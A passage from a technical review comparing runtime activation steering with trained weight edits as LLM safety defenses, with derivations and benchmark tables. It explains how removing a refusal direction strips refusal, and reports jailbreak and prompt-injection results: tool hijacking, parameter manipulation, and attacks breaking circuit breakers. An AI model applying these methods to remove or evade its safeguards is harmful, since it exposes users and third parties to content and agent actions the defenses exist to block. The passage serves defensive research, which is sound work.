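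Runtime code can also remove a direction from the activations. If d is a unit vector, the edit to an activation h is h' = h − d(dᵀh), where dᵀh is the activation's score along d. This is the same as multiplying h by I − ddᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Arditi and colleagues proved that removing d at every layer and token is equivalent to replacing W with (I − ddᵀ)W for every matrix W that writes to the residual stream.

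Suppose the stream holds x, and a matrix then writes Wz to it. The runtime edit gives

(I − ddᵀ)(x + Wz) = (I − ddᵀ)x + (I − ddᵀ)Wz

If the code has already removed d from x, the first term on the right is x. The result is x + (I − ddᵀ)Wz, which is exactly what the stream holds after the edited matrix writes to it. The same argument applies to the next write. The argument has to start with the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and cover every attention and MLP output, including any biases.

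For d = (0.6, 0.8), the matrix I − ddᵀ has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Suppose the embedding writes (2, 1) and the next layer writes Wz = (1, 5), where W has rows (1, 0) and (2, 3) and z = (1, 1).

- **Runtime code** turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). The layer adds (1, 5), which gives (1.8, 4.4), and the code removes d again, leaving (−0.96, 0.72).
- **Edited weights** make the embedding write (0.8, −0.6) directly. The new W has rows (−0.32, −1.44) and (0.24, 1.08), so it writes (−1.76, 1.32). The sum is (−0.96, 0.72).

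If the developer edits W but not the embedding, the same z leaves the stream at (2, 1) + (−1.76, 1.32) = (0.24, 2.32). The component along d is still 2.0, all of it from the embedding.

Arditi and colleagues used this edit as an attack, to strip refusal from a model. A defender can strengthen the refusal direction instead. Glass and colleagues, who test whether later fine-tuning undoes such edits, amplify a direction d by replacing W with W + a·ddᵀW. With a = 1, a jailbroken request that scores 2.2 along the refusal direction would score 4.4, and a harmless one that scores 1.6 would score 3.2. Because amplification multiplies the existing score, it can't restore a signal that a jailbreak has erased.

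Runtime code also matches the weight edit less closely when amplifying a direction than when removing it. Removing a direction twice has the same effect as removing it once, but code that doubles the score after every layer doubles the earlier layers' contributions repeatedly. The edited matrices double each contribution only once.

### Trained changes that act like a vector

A trained change can also be a steering vector. The smallest LoRA adapter, of rank 1, has ΔW = uaᵀ, where u and a are vectors. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that this adapter always adds the direction u, and the layer's input z only sets how much. If u is (3, 4) and the score aᵀz is 0.9 on a harmful request and 0.1 on a harmless one, the adapter adds (2.7, 3.6) to the first and (0.3, 0.4) to the second. It is therefore a steering vector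 whose strength depends on the input, which a constant bias can't reproduce.

Larger adapters can end up working in much the same way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that trained adapters add to a model on 20 tokens of training text and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between any two of these 40 vectors was almost always close to 1 or −1. The adapters had learned to add a single direction, sometimes only under certain conditions.

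*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning on math problems. The vectors improved accuracy about as much as full training for nearly all pairs of model and dataset, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps. The paper's working assumption is that a vector can only amplify abilities the model already has. If that is right, steering should work well for refusal, because a safety-trained model can already refuse.

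Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* why steering and weight edits often have similar effects. They compared a small change to an MLP's input with a small change to its weights. Ignoring products of small changes, they found that the effects have the same form except for one term, which comes from changing the MLP's output matrix. Editing the activation after the MLP can supply that term, and editing it after the whole layer also covers changes in attention.

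They tested this by training a small low-rank map after every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On six benchmarks, average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, while the maps had at most 0.04 percent as many parameters as the model. With a single constant vector per layer instead, the average gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points. Simple edits can evidently reproduce much of what fine-tuning does, but part of it depends on the input.

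### Translating an adapter into a steering vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from a trained adapter and compute a vector that imitates it. Let s be the adapter's strength, where s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the fully adapted one. At a given layer, the activation h'(x, s) depends on the input x and on s, usually along a curve. They replace the curve with its tangent at s = 0:

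h'(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s · (derivative of h' with respect to s, at s = 0)

The derivative is a vector, so this is the ordinary steering formula, except that the vector depends on the input. Averaging it over many prompts gives a constant vector. If there are several adapters, their vectors add up.

Both steps introduce an error, and Kunda and colleagues prove a limit on each. For one adapter, the error from using the tangent is at most ½Cs², where C is the sum of each activation entry's largest second derivative between 0 and s. Suppose the true activation is (1 + 3s, 2 + 4s + s²). Its derivative at zero is (3, 4), so at s = 1 the tangent predicts (4, 6), while the true value is (4, 7). The error is 1, which equals the limit because C is 2. At s = 0.5 the error is 0.25.

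The mean squared error from averaging is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two activations in the sample and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes as the activation changes. For example, if the derivative is (3, 4) on one prompt and (1, 4) on another, the average is (2, 4). It differs from each by 1 in the first coordinate, so the mean squared error is 1. The vector is therefore most accurate when the adapter is weak and does nearly the same thing to every prompt. Kunda and colleagues also developed HeRD-Merging, a way of combining adapters that adds correction terms to keep both errors small.

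They trained adapters for three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, sophisticated language) and requested the styles alone and in combination. Steering at one layer with their vectors produced the requested styles 46.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 30.3 percent for the best of five other activation methods. The table compares these vectors with the merged adapters, which change weights at all layers. It shows the percentage of answers with the requested style, and all results use HeRD-Merging.

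| | Vector at one layer | Vectors at all layers | Adapters kept as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 |

With vectors at all layers, steering kept most of the adapters' effect on Qwen but only about half on the other two models. Analogies were the hardest to reproduce with vectors. On Mistral, the adapters produced them 76.0 percent of the time, while the all-layer vectors did so 0.3 percent of the time. Refusal might be easier to reproduce, since a single direction largely controls it, but the experiments covered only writing style.

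### Where the equivalence ends

Gated steering has no equivalent among fixed weight edits. CAST adds the refusal vector only when the prompt passes a test, while a bias term adds it every time, and no change to a single matrix creates a threshold. MLP neurons do respond mainly when their input passes some level, so developers could train a model to imitate the gate, but the result would be a new trained defense that might make different mistakes.

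Sheng and colleagues' AlphaSteer falls in between. Its edit, h + λΔh, depends on the activation but has no threshold. If the code applies the edit at every token, the matrix Δ can become an extra linear layer in the model. Developers can't fold this layer into the existing matrices, as they can when removing a direction everywhere, because the edit changes the whole stream at one layer and the earlier layers still have to read the original stream.

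An edit at selected tokens isn't a bias either, because a bias changes every position. CC-Delta skips special tokens, such as the markers between turns, because few of them appeared in the autoencoders' training data. Skipping them could matter a good deal, since Arditi and colleagues read the refusal direction at the markers after a request, among other places.

Even a simple linear edit to the residual stream can differ from retraining a matrix. Adila and colleagues give an example in which a layer computes x + F(x), where F is ReLU. An input of 2 gives 2 + 2 = 4, and an input of −2 gives −2 + 0 = −2. Suppose we want to keep the 4 but change the −2 to −1. Rescaling F can't do this, because F is zero at −2. Halving the whole sum gives −1 but also turns the 4 into 2. Tripling F and then halving the sum gives 0.5x + 1.5F(x), which produces both 4 and −1. Adila and colleagues found that training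 weights and activation edits together often works better than training either alone.

They also caution that their equivalence holds for small changes and may fail for large ones. RR aims for a large change on harmful text and a small one on harmless text. The adapter therefore behaves more like a gated edit than a constant vector, and a tangent at s = 0 probably describes it poorly.

Training also affects how a model responds to steering. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes three base models, each trained to refuse by three methods on matched data. The components that controlled refusal varied with the method. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one attention head had the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning, but an MLP did after fine-tuning with written reasoning. Adding a refusal vector at strength 5 cut the first model's score on a subset of MMLU from 35.5 to 16.5 percent and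 the second's from 31.5 to 24.5 percent. Steering barely reduced the accuracy of the Gemma-2-9B models. A steering vector relies on the mechanisms present after training, so it can't replace the training.

### Differences that depend on deployment

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering belongs in the same family as fine-tuning and prompting. They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behavior to meet new requirements, whatever the mechanism. But they still distinguish the methods, saying that weights define a landscape of possible behaviors, fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, and steering changes the path through it. They recommend changing weights for global, lasting changes and steering for conditional or temporary ones. They base this on a reading of earlier papers and describe their ratings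 as indicative.

A constant vector produces the same answers whether it is added by steering code or stored in a bias term, so the landscape image doesn't suit it. The vector is easy to remove only if the provider stores it separately from the weights.

A trained defense can have the same advantage. Circuit breakers are trained as a LoRA adapter, so a provider can keep the adapter's two thin matrices, A and B, apart from the original W and compute

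Wz + m · B(Az)

Setting m = 1 applies the circuit breakers, and setting m = 0 restores the original model. The server can set m separately for each request, for instance to turn the defense off for an approved security team. It could also run a detector and turn the adapter on only for suspicious prompts. That would avoid side effects on other prompts, but jailbreaks could fool the detector just as they can fool CAST's gate. Ostermann and colleagues themselves class adapters as modular and non-persistent.

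This isn't specific to circuit breakers, since Assogba and colleagues trained their latent adversarial training baseline as an adapter too. The multiplier can also take values between 0 and 1, as in the formula from Xu, Wu and colleagues. But training optimizes the defense only at m = 1, and half the strength may not give half the protection, so developers would have to test every setting they use.

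Once the provider merges the adapter into W, it can no longer switch the adapter on and off. The merged model gives the same answers as the model with m = 1, apart from rounding, but every copy of the weights now includes the defense. The same is true of a steering vector stored as a bias, but not of one stored in the provider's serving code. Reversibility, control over individual requests and whether a downloaded model includes the defense therefore depend on deployment. Thresholds, selected tokens and changes that vary with the input across many layers are mathematical differences, which remain however the provider stores the defense.

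## Which resists attack better

Papers that introduce a defense usually compare it with others of the same kind. A few studies test runtime and weight-based defenses on the same models, and they disagree about which kind resists attack better. These comparisons are fair only if the defenses reduce the model's usefulness on ordinary requests by about the same amount. They can also overstate a defense's strength, since an attack that worked on the undefended model may fail on the defended one only because nobody has adapted it.

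### Comparing defenses at the same cost

Assogba and colleagues compared their steering method, CC-Delta, with circuit breakers and LAT on the same four models. They applied twelve fixed jailbreaks to each of 404 harmful requests, which gave 4,848 prompts. Two StrongREJECT judges scored each answer for harm, and the safety score is 100 minus the average harm score. The utility score averages MMLU, IFEval and a judge model's rating of how fluent the answers are.

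Because CC-Delta is adjustable, the paper gives its safest setting under various limits on lost utility. In the table, "mild" means none of the three utility measures fell by more than 10 points, and "strongest" means there was no limit. The reminder is a safety instruction added to the prompt. Each cell gives safety, then utility.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
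| No defense | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
| Reminder | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
| CC-Delta, mild | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
| CC-Delta, strongest | 99.6 / 32.4 | 98.9 / 21.9 | 99.3 / 31.2 | 99.2 / 36.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 83.2 / 34.6 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 86.2 / 50.7 |
| LAT | 91.3 / 65.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

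Assogba and colleagues write that LAT reached a higher peak safety than CC-Delta on every model except Llama. In their table, this is true only for Gemma-2-9B, where LAT leads by 0.4 points. On Gemma-2-2B and Qwen, CC-Delta at its strongest was safer than LAT by 8 and 20 points. But the steered models could barely write a fluent sentence at that strength, so peak safety is a poor way to rank these defenses.

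At settings that leave the model usable, the trained defenses often did better. On Qwen, LAT scored 79.5 on safety and lost 1.7 points of utility, while mild CC-Delta scored 70.4 and lost 5.3. On Llama, circuit breakers matched mild CC-Delta on safety and lost no utility, although the reminder did slightly better than either.

LAT did much more damage to Llama. The model's safety score was 99.8, but its IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 17.4. Assogba and colleagues report that CC-Delta made Llama about as safe as LAT did, with much better utility. That claim must rest on results at intermediate settings, which the paper plots but doesn't list, because CC-Delta at its strongest setting left Llama with lower utility than LAT did.

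Circuit breakers score badly for utility on the other three models mainly because the fluency rating fell from about 100 to between 0.9 and 3.3. The judge model rated answers to plain harmful requests, and RR trains the model to break down on such requests, so a low rating can mean that the defense worked. Without fluency, circuit breakers lowered Qwen's average on the other two measures by only 2.2 points and made it safer than LAT did. The two Gemma models did get worse at ordinary tasks, with IFEval falling by 19 points on the smaller one and 46 on the larger.

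The three methods also had different advantages. CC-Delta's scores come from a sweep of settings on each model, while circuit breakers and LAT each have one trained version per model. LAT's side effects varied so much between models that a gentler version might have suited Llama better. The trained defenses used the datasets from their original papers, about twice as much data as CC-Delta used, but CC-Delta's data included five of the twelve test jailbreaks, with different requests inside them.

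A smaller experiment by Zou and colleagues controls the side effects better. They left the model's weights alone and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads one layer's activations at each token of the answer. If the probe flagged any token as harmful, the code stopped the answer and showed a refusal instead. This is a runtime defense but not steering, because the probe reads the activations without editing them.

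They trained two probes, a linear one and a small neural network (the MLP probe), on the same texts they had used for RR. They set each probe's threshold so that it stopped about as many harmless WildChat requests as the RR model refused. The table gives the percentage of those requests refused, followed by ASR, also in percent.

| | Mistral: linear probe | MLP probe | RR | Llama-3: linear probe | MLP probe | RR |
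|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| No attack | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Handwritten | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 27.5 | 26.2 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| GCG | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Input embedding | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| **Average ASR** | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

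Without a defense, the average ASR was 80.6 percent for Mistral and 32.6 percent for Llama-3, so the probes provided most of the protection that RR did. On Mistral, the MLP probe beat RR against two of the attacks. Part of its shortfall elsewhere came from plain harmful requests without a jailbreak. It let through 12.5 percent of these on Mistral, compared with 4.9 percent for RR, so it must have misclassified some harmful answers as harmless.

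Zou and colleagues point out that the attacker in this test did not know about the probe. GCG and the embedding attack optimized against the RR model itself, but when the probe was the defense, they optimized only against the model it monitored. RR resisted the attacks better even though its test was harder. Zou and colleagues suggest using both defenses, since a probe can monitor a retrained model as easily as an ordinary one.

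### Where each defense leaves gaps

In their survey of jailbreaks, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called Security Cube and ran 13 attacks against five defenses on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Circuit breakers were the only weight-based defense. Hidden State Guard came closest to a runtime defense on activations. It runs each prompt through an extra model and uses a classifier on that model's hidden states to block harmful prompts before the protected model answers. The other three defenses were a safety reminder in the system prompt, the classifier LlamaGuard, and Aligner, a model that rewrites answers. None of the five was a steering method, so the benchmark is relevant to the detection half of gated steering but not to the steering itself.

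Their main measure is the defense success rate (DSR), the share of successful attacks that a defense prevents:

DSR = (ASR without the defense − ASR with it) / ASR without the defense

A defense can have a high DSR and still leave a high ASR. Cutting the ASR from 80 to 20 percent gives a DSR of 75 percent, and so does cutting it from 8 to 2 percent, but in the first case the model still answers ten times as many harmful requests. When the undefended ASR is low, the DSR also depends on a handful of requests.

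The table gives the DSR in percent for the two defenses that matter most here, with an average over all 13 attacks calculated from the individual results.

| | Circuit breakers: Mistral | Llama-3 | Hidden State Guard: Mistral | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker (several turns) | 62.9 | 24.3 | 31.8 | 45.5 |
| Multijail (other languages) | 86.3 | 78.1 | 20.3 | 48.9 |
| CodeAttacker (request as code) | 80.1 | 28.7 | 100 | 100 |
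| DrAttack (request in pieces) | 23.0 | 96.8 | 100 | 100 |
| PAIR | 46.5 | 76.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 68.7 | 60.6 | 99.5 | 100 |
| **Average of 13 attacks** | 71.5 | 76.6 | 88.2 | 91.7 |

Hidden State Guard prevented more than 96 percent of successes for 11 of the 13 attacks on both models. Circuit breakers were less consistent, preventing 80 percent of the code attack's successes on Mistral but only 29 percent on Llama-3. Against the attack that splits the request into pieces, they did better on Llama-3 than on Mistral, although that attack rarely worked on the undefended Llama-3.

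The plain reminder averaged 91 percent on Llama-3, well above circuit breakers and close to Hidden State Guard, but only 31 percent on Mistral. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker safety training, since the reminder relies on that training. In Assogba and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1, the reminder also beat circuit breakers by three points on safety. When a defense scores well on a well-trained model, much of the score may come from the model itself.

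Attacks spread over several turns got past both defenses. Without a defense, ActorBreaker succeeded on 68 percent of requests to Llama-3 and 76 percent of those to Mistral. The DSRs imply that it still succeeded on about 51 percent for Llama-3 and 28 percent for Mistral with circuit breakers, and about 37 and 52 percent with Hidden State Guard. The circuit breaker result is unsurprising because Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

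Hidden State Guard was also weak against requests in other languages, which circuit breakers handled well. This difference is a better reason to combine the two than either average. Xu and colleagues recommend testing combinations of a trained defense and a runtime filter, but did not test any.

Xu and colleagues' comparison favors the filter because it measured side effects only on logic, mathematics and questions about American football. None of these sound dangerous, so a filter can block many harmless questions about medicines or locks without changing the scores. Zou and colleagues matched their probes to RR on harmless requests, and RR came out ahead. In the comparison without that control, the filter beat circuit breakers. The two filters are different systems, so the missing control may not fully explain the opposite results, but it makes the Security Cube ranking hard to trust.

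The benchmark also leaves out prefilling, which circuit breakers handle well.

### Attackers who adapt

The PAIR attack adapts only in a limited way, because it has no information about the defense in use. Assogba and colleagues ran it against their steering methods. Without a defense, the four models' safety scores under PAIR were between 17 and 22, and mild steering with CC-Delta raised them to between 25 and 36. To get every model above 75, the researchers had to let a utility measure fall by as much as 50 points.

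They also tried a commercial moderation service that checked only the incoming prompt. It scored between 36 and 39, better than mild CC-Delta on all four models, but they did not measure how many harmless prompts it blocked. They did not run PAIR against circuit breakers or LAT, so their results don't establish which kind of defense better resists an attacker who keeps trying.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, used a stronger version of the embedding test from the original circuit-breaker paper and raised the attack success rate from 9.6 percent on Llama-3 and 15.7 percent on Mistral to 100 percent on both.

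In the same test, the attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. The result shows that circuit breakers add little protection at this level of access, not that they weaken a model. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat model unrealistically strong for proprietary models and relevant mostly to open-weight ones. They checked a sample of the answers by hand and found that the judge had made few errors.

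This result also affects the comparison with probes, because that comparison used the weaker embedding test. Without that test, the average attack success rate on Llama-3 is 1.5 percent for RR and 5.5 percent for the MLP probe. On Mistral, it is 10.1 percent for RR and 14.6 percent for the probe. RR still has the lower rate on both models, but the comparison did not include attacks adapted to either defense.

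*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) looks more closely at adaptive attackers, but in a related problem, prompt injection. In prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an AI agent reads while doing the user's task. The paper compares a steering defense with a trained one on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

CounterSteer looks for a direction in the residual stream that separates cases in which the model follows an embedded instruction from cases in which it resists. Before using the direction, Russinovich checks that subtracting it reduces injection-following and, where there is room for an increase, that adding it has the opposite effect. While the model reads the output of a tool, the code subtracts a multiple of the direction, v, from every token of that output and restores the activation's original length:

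h' = ‖h‖ · (h − v) / ‖h − v‖

If h is (3, 4) and v is (3, 0), the subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling to the original length of 5 gives (0, 5). The code applies this edit to all tool output, whether or not it looks suspicious, so unlike CAST it has no gate for an attacker to evade.

The trained defense in this comparison is SecAlign, a published method that fine-tunes the model on pairs of answers so that it prefers the one that ignores the injected instruction. Russinovich trained a SecAlign version of the same model. SecAlign trains on the model's outputs, while RR and LAT target its activations, so SecAlign's results don't transfer directly to those defenses.

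Russinovich then ran the same search against each defense, trying 24 wordings of each injection and counting a sample as broken if any of them worked. Some injections attempted tool hijacking, in which the agent makes a call the user never asked for, such as sending an email. Others attempted parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the right call but with a value chosen by the attacker, such as a different recipient. The table gives the results for parameter manipulation on 18 samples. Spotlighting marks retrieved text with delimiters, and CachePrune prunes what the model has cached from that text.

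| | Samples broken, of 18 | Successful attempts, percent |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18 | 70.8 |
| Spotlighting | 18 | 59.5 |
| CachePrune | 17 | 60.4 |
| CounterSteer | 13 | 30.3 |
| SecAlign | 1 | 0.2 |

For tool hijacking, the search broke 3 of 18 samples with CounterSteer and none with SecAlign. Eighteen samples is a small test, but the difference in parameter manipulation is unlikely to be chance. There, the 95 percent interval for the share of samples broken is 49 to 88 percent with CounterSteer and 1 to 26 percent with SecAlign.

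Under a stricter count, where a failure requires the attacker's exact text to appear, CounterSteer failed on 1 sample and SecAlign on none. Even the undefended model failed on only 3, so this count does little to distinguish the defenses.

Russinovich cautions that the wordings in the search came from the same grid that SecAlign trained on, so the result shows robustness to familiar kinds of wording and not to new ones. The caveat also applies partly to CounterSteer, because its direction came from contrasts built on that grid. Although both defenses were built using this style of attack, training gave much more protection against it than steering did.

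The likely reason is that the model decides whether to follow injected text after reading it, so subtracting a vector during reading can't remove that decision. For parameter manipulation, Russinovich trained linear probes on the activations of the injected text to predict whether the model would follow it. They barely beat chance, with an AUC of 0.53 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Similar probes scored between 0.82 and 0.90 at the point where the model wrote the manipulated value.

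Russinovich also tried steering while the model was writing its answer, but this helped little. On a separate set of 65 samples, 4 attacks succeeded instead of 5, and the search still broke 11 of the 18 samples. Steering can't always use a readable signal, so proposals to steer later in the answer, on the grounds that the harm signal returns there, may not work.

The gap between CounterSteer and SecAlign nearly disappeared in broader tests. On 180 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under prompt injection, fixed attacks succeeded 12 times against CounterSteer, 9 times against SecAlign, and 62 times with no defense. AutoDojo is an adaptive version that rewrites its injections over six rounds against the defended agent. The table gives AutoDojo's success rate in percent, averaged over up to 36 combinations of setting and goal. AGRI inserts text into the model's reasoning when a probe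 detects an injection, and PromptGuard-2 is a classifier that deletes retrieved text it flags.

| | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3 | 73.0 |
| PromptGuard-2 | 52.7 | 67.0 |
| CachePrune | 30.5 | 55.8 |
| CounterSteer | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| SecAlign | 16.0 | not tested |
| AGRI | 14.3 | 41.1 |

Most of the attacks that got past CounterSteer worked before the attacker adapted them. On gpt-oss-20b, the starting injections succeeded 14.7 percent of the time, and six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 points. Many of the remaining successes came from banking tasks in which the user asks the agent to pay whatever a document lists and the document contains a false item. The agent is following the user's own instruction, so there is no injected command for the steering vector to suppress. SecAlign did about as badly on these tasks. Neither kind of defense can fix this without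 a record of which sources the user trusts.

AGRI's results show that a runtime defense can carry over poorly between models. It was the best of the six defenses on gpt-oss-20b, but on Qwen it let through more than twice as many attacks as CounterSteer. The probe often detected the injection, but the model still carried it out.

Full knowledge of the defense helped the attacker less than one might expect. Russinovich gave a gradient-based attack the exact vector and its strength, and it succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. The same attack strings succeeded in 22 of 52 cases on the undefended model, slightly fewer than ordinary injections did. When the gradient attack aimed at parameter manipulation, it did no better than an ordinary injection, which Russinovich treats as a limit of the attack, not proof of robustness. The simple search over wordings had already broken most of the parameter-manipulation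 samples.

Fixed tests hid most of the difference between the two defenses. On a fixed set of parameter attacks, 4.5 percent succeeded against CounterSteer and none against SecAlign, but the search succeeded on 72 percent of its samples against CounterSteer and 6 percent against SecAlign. The ASR against circuit breakers rose from 9.6 percent to 100 percent when the test improved. For either kind of defense, an ASR measured with prompts written before the defense existed is best read as a minimum.

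Training has so far held up better than steering against attackers who search for attacks that work, but the evidence is one small test on one model, with wordings that the training had covered. For ordinary jailbreaks, none of these studies ran the main experiment, in which an attacker optimizes separately against a steered and a retrained copy of the same model, with both copies refusing the same share of harmless requests.

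## Side effects on ordinary use

A defense also affects people who never try to jailbreak the model. The model may refuse harmless requests or answer them less accurately. These problems don't always occur together, so a defense can do well on a test for one and badly on a test for the other.

### Holding one feature at a fixed value

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small model that had already had extensive safety training. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer. To find features linked to refusal, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then fixed each of these in turn at a high value and counted refusals on 250 test prompts.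 Feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

The steering code clamps this feature, which means setting it to a constant c whatever the input. As with CC-Delta, the rest of the autoencoder's work cancels, and only the change to that feature remains:

h' = h + (c − z) · w

Here z is the feature's normal value on that token and w is the feature's decoder vector. Suppose c is 12, and the feature's normal value is 4 on a harmful request and 0 on a math problem. The code adds 8w on the harmful request and 12w on the math problem. Clamping can therefore move harmless inputs the furthest, because the feature is normally inactive on them.

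The single-turn tests used XSTest and WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes role-play and hypothetical scenarios. In the multi-turn test, Crescendo, GPT-4o played an attacker who starts with innocent questions and works toward a harmful request over up to ten turns. It held 90 to 110 conversations on each of five topics. All figures in the table are percentages. The gated version clamps the feature to 12 only when a separate classifier flags the prompt as unsafe.

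| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Safety instruction | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 | 85.9 |
| Crescendo success rate | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 | not tested |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 | 9.1 |
| Safe XSTest questions refused | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 55.2 | 22.0 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 66.2 |
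| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 | 84.7 |

Steering made the model much harder to jailbreak, but at the stronger setting the model refused two thirds of the safe WildGuard prompts and scored little better on MMLU than the 25 expected from guessing. A written safety instruction stopped slightly more Crescendo attacks than steering and barely affected accuracy, but it caused more refusals on XSTest.

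The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it gave wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused a benchmark question. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. Accuracy fell in every category, including math, and dropped from 81 to 27 percent in high school world history. Running the autoencoder without steering left MMLU at 66.5 and GSM8K at 85.7, so the autoencoder itself did not cause the drop.

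They also clamped a feature linked to Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety. Accuracy fell by as much or more on some benchmarks, and the model generated a claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage seems to come from forcing a feature to an unusual value on every input, whatever the feature represents.

How much steering degrades ordinary use depends on which attack the provider wants to stop. Clamping two refusal features to 5 cut GCG's success rate from 53.8 to 8.0 percent and left the GSM8K score at 83.7, but the attacker had optimized the suffixes against the unsteered model. PAIR was harder to stop. Clamping feature 22373 to 8 lowered its success rate only from 91.4 to 70.3 percent, and reducing it to 10 percent required clamping the feature to 12, which halved the GSM8K score.

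A smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows that a test such as XSTest can miss this kind of damage. With one feature clamped to 2.5, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8 to 80.0 percent. Refusals of XSTest's safe questions stayed at 8.0 percent, but refusals of safe WildGuard prompts rose from 3.1 to 11.9 percent and the GSM8K score fell from 78.9 to 60.7. At 3.0, the GSM8K score fell to 7.1. (The paper's main table gives 60.65 for XSTest at the 2.5 setting, which is probably a copying error because the GSM8K score in the same row is identical.)

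The gate recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on Phi-3 Mini and kept most of the gain in safety. But the classifier and many of the test prompts came from the same project, WildGuard, so the gate may work less well on other prompts.

### Edits that depend on the input

AlphaSteer and TERM adjust their edits based on the activations, without a separate classifier. Dang and colleagues compared them on XSTest and six jailbreak attacks. The table also includes the paper's results for the models without a defense. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

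| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe XSTest questions refused** | | | |
| No defense | 7.2 | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 8.8 | 4.4 | 20.8 |
| TERM | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| **Average ASR, six attacks** | | | |
| No defense | 59.2 | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 8.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| TERM | 3.0 | 1.7 | 10.8 |

AlphaSteer's side effects were small: on the 250 safe questions, it caused four more refusals on Llama, one more on Qwen and ten more on Gemma. Most of the gap between the methods comes from TERM, which made the models refuse less than they did undefended. Dang and colleagues found that their edit moved the activations of XSTest questions away from the refusal direction and those of GCG prompts toward it. On Gemma, though, TERM let through many more attacks than AlphaSteer.

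TERM's low refusal rates also depend on its settings. Dang and colleagues tried different layers, window sizes and strengths on Llama, and the settings they used had the lowest XSTest refusal rate in each trial. If they chose the settings from those results, 1.2 percent is an optimistic estimate of the refusal rate on new prompts. When they applied the edit at the last layer instead of layer 12, the model refused at least 96 percent of XSTest's safe questions. It still blocked at least 96 percent of attacks, so testing only against attacks would not have revealed the excess refusals.

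The comparison may also combine results from different tests. The AlphaSteer figure for the cipher attack on Llama is the same as the one in Sheng and colleagues' own paper, but Dang and colleagues ran TERM themselves.

Researchers also disagree about AlphaSteer's effect on general ability. Sheng and colleagues found scores close to the original models'. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that its re-implementation of AlphaSteer had a worse trade-off in MMLU accuracy, especially on Qwen2.5-7B. One possible reason is that Sheng and colleagues compute the null space from the last token of each harmless prompt, so the constraint doesn't protect other tokens if the code edits them too. TERM also lowered GSM8K scores by 2.7 points on Llama and 3.8 on Qwen, though MMLU changed by less than one point.

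### Steering a model to refuse less

A provider whose model refuses too much can steer it toward answering. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested whether this correction is safe, using four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and five ways of finding a steering direction, including a plain difference in means. Each direction came from only 256 training examples.

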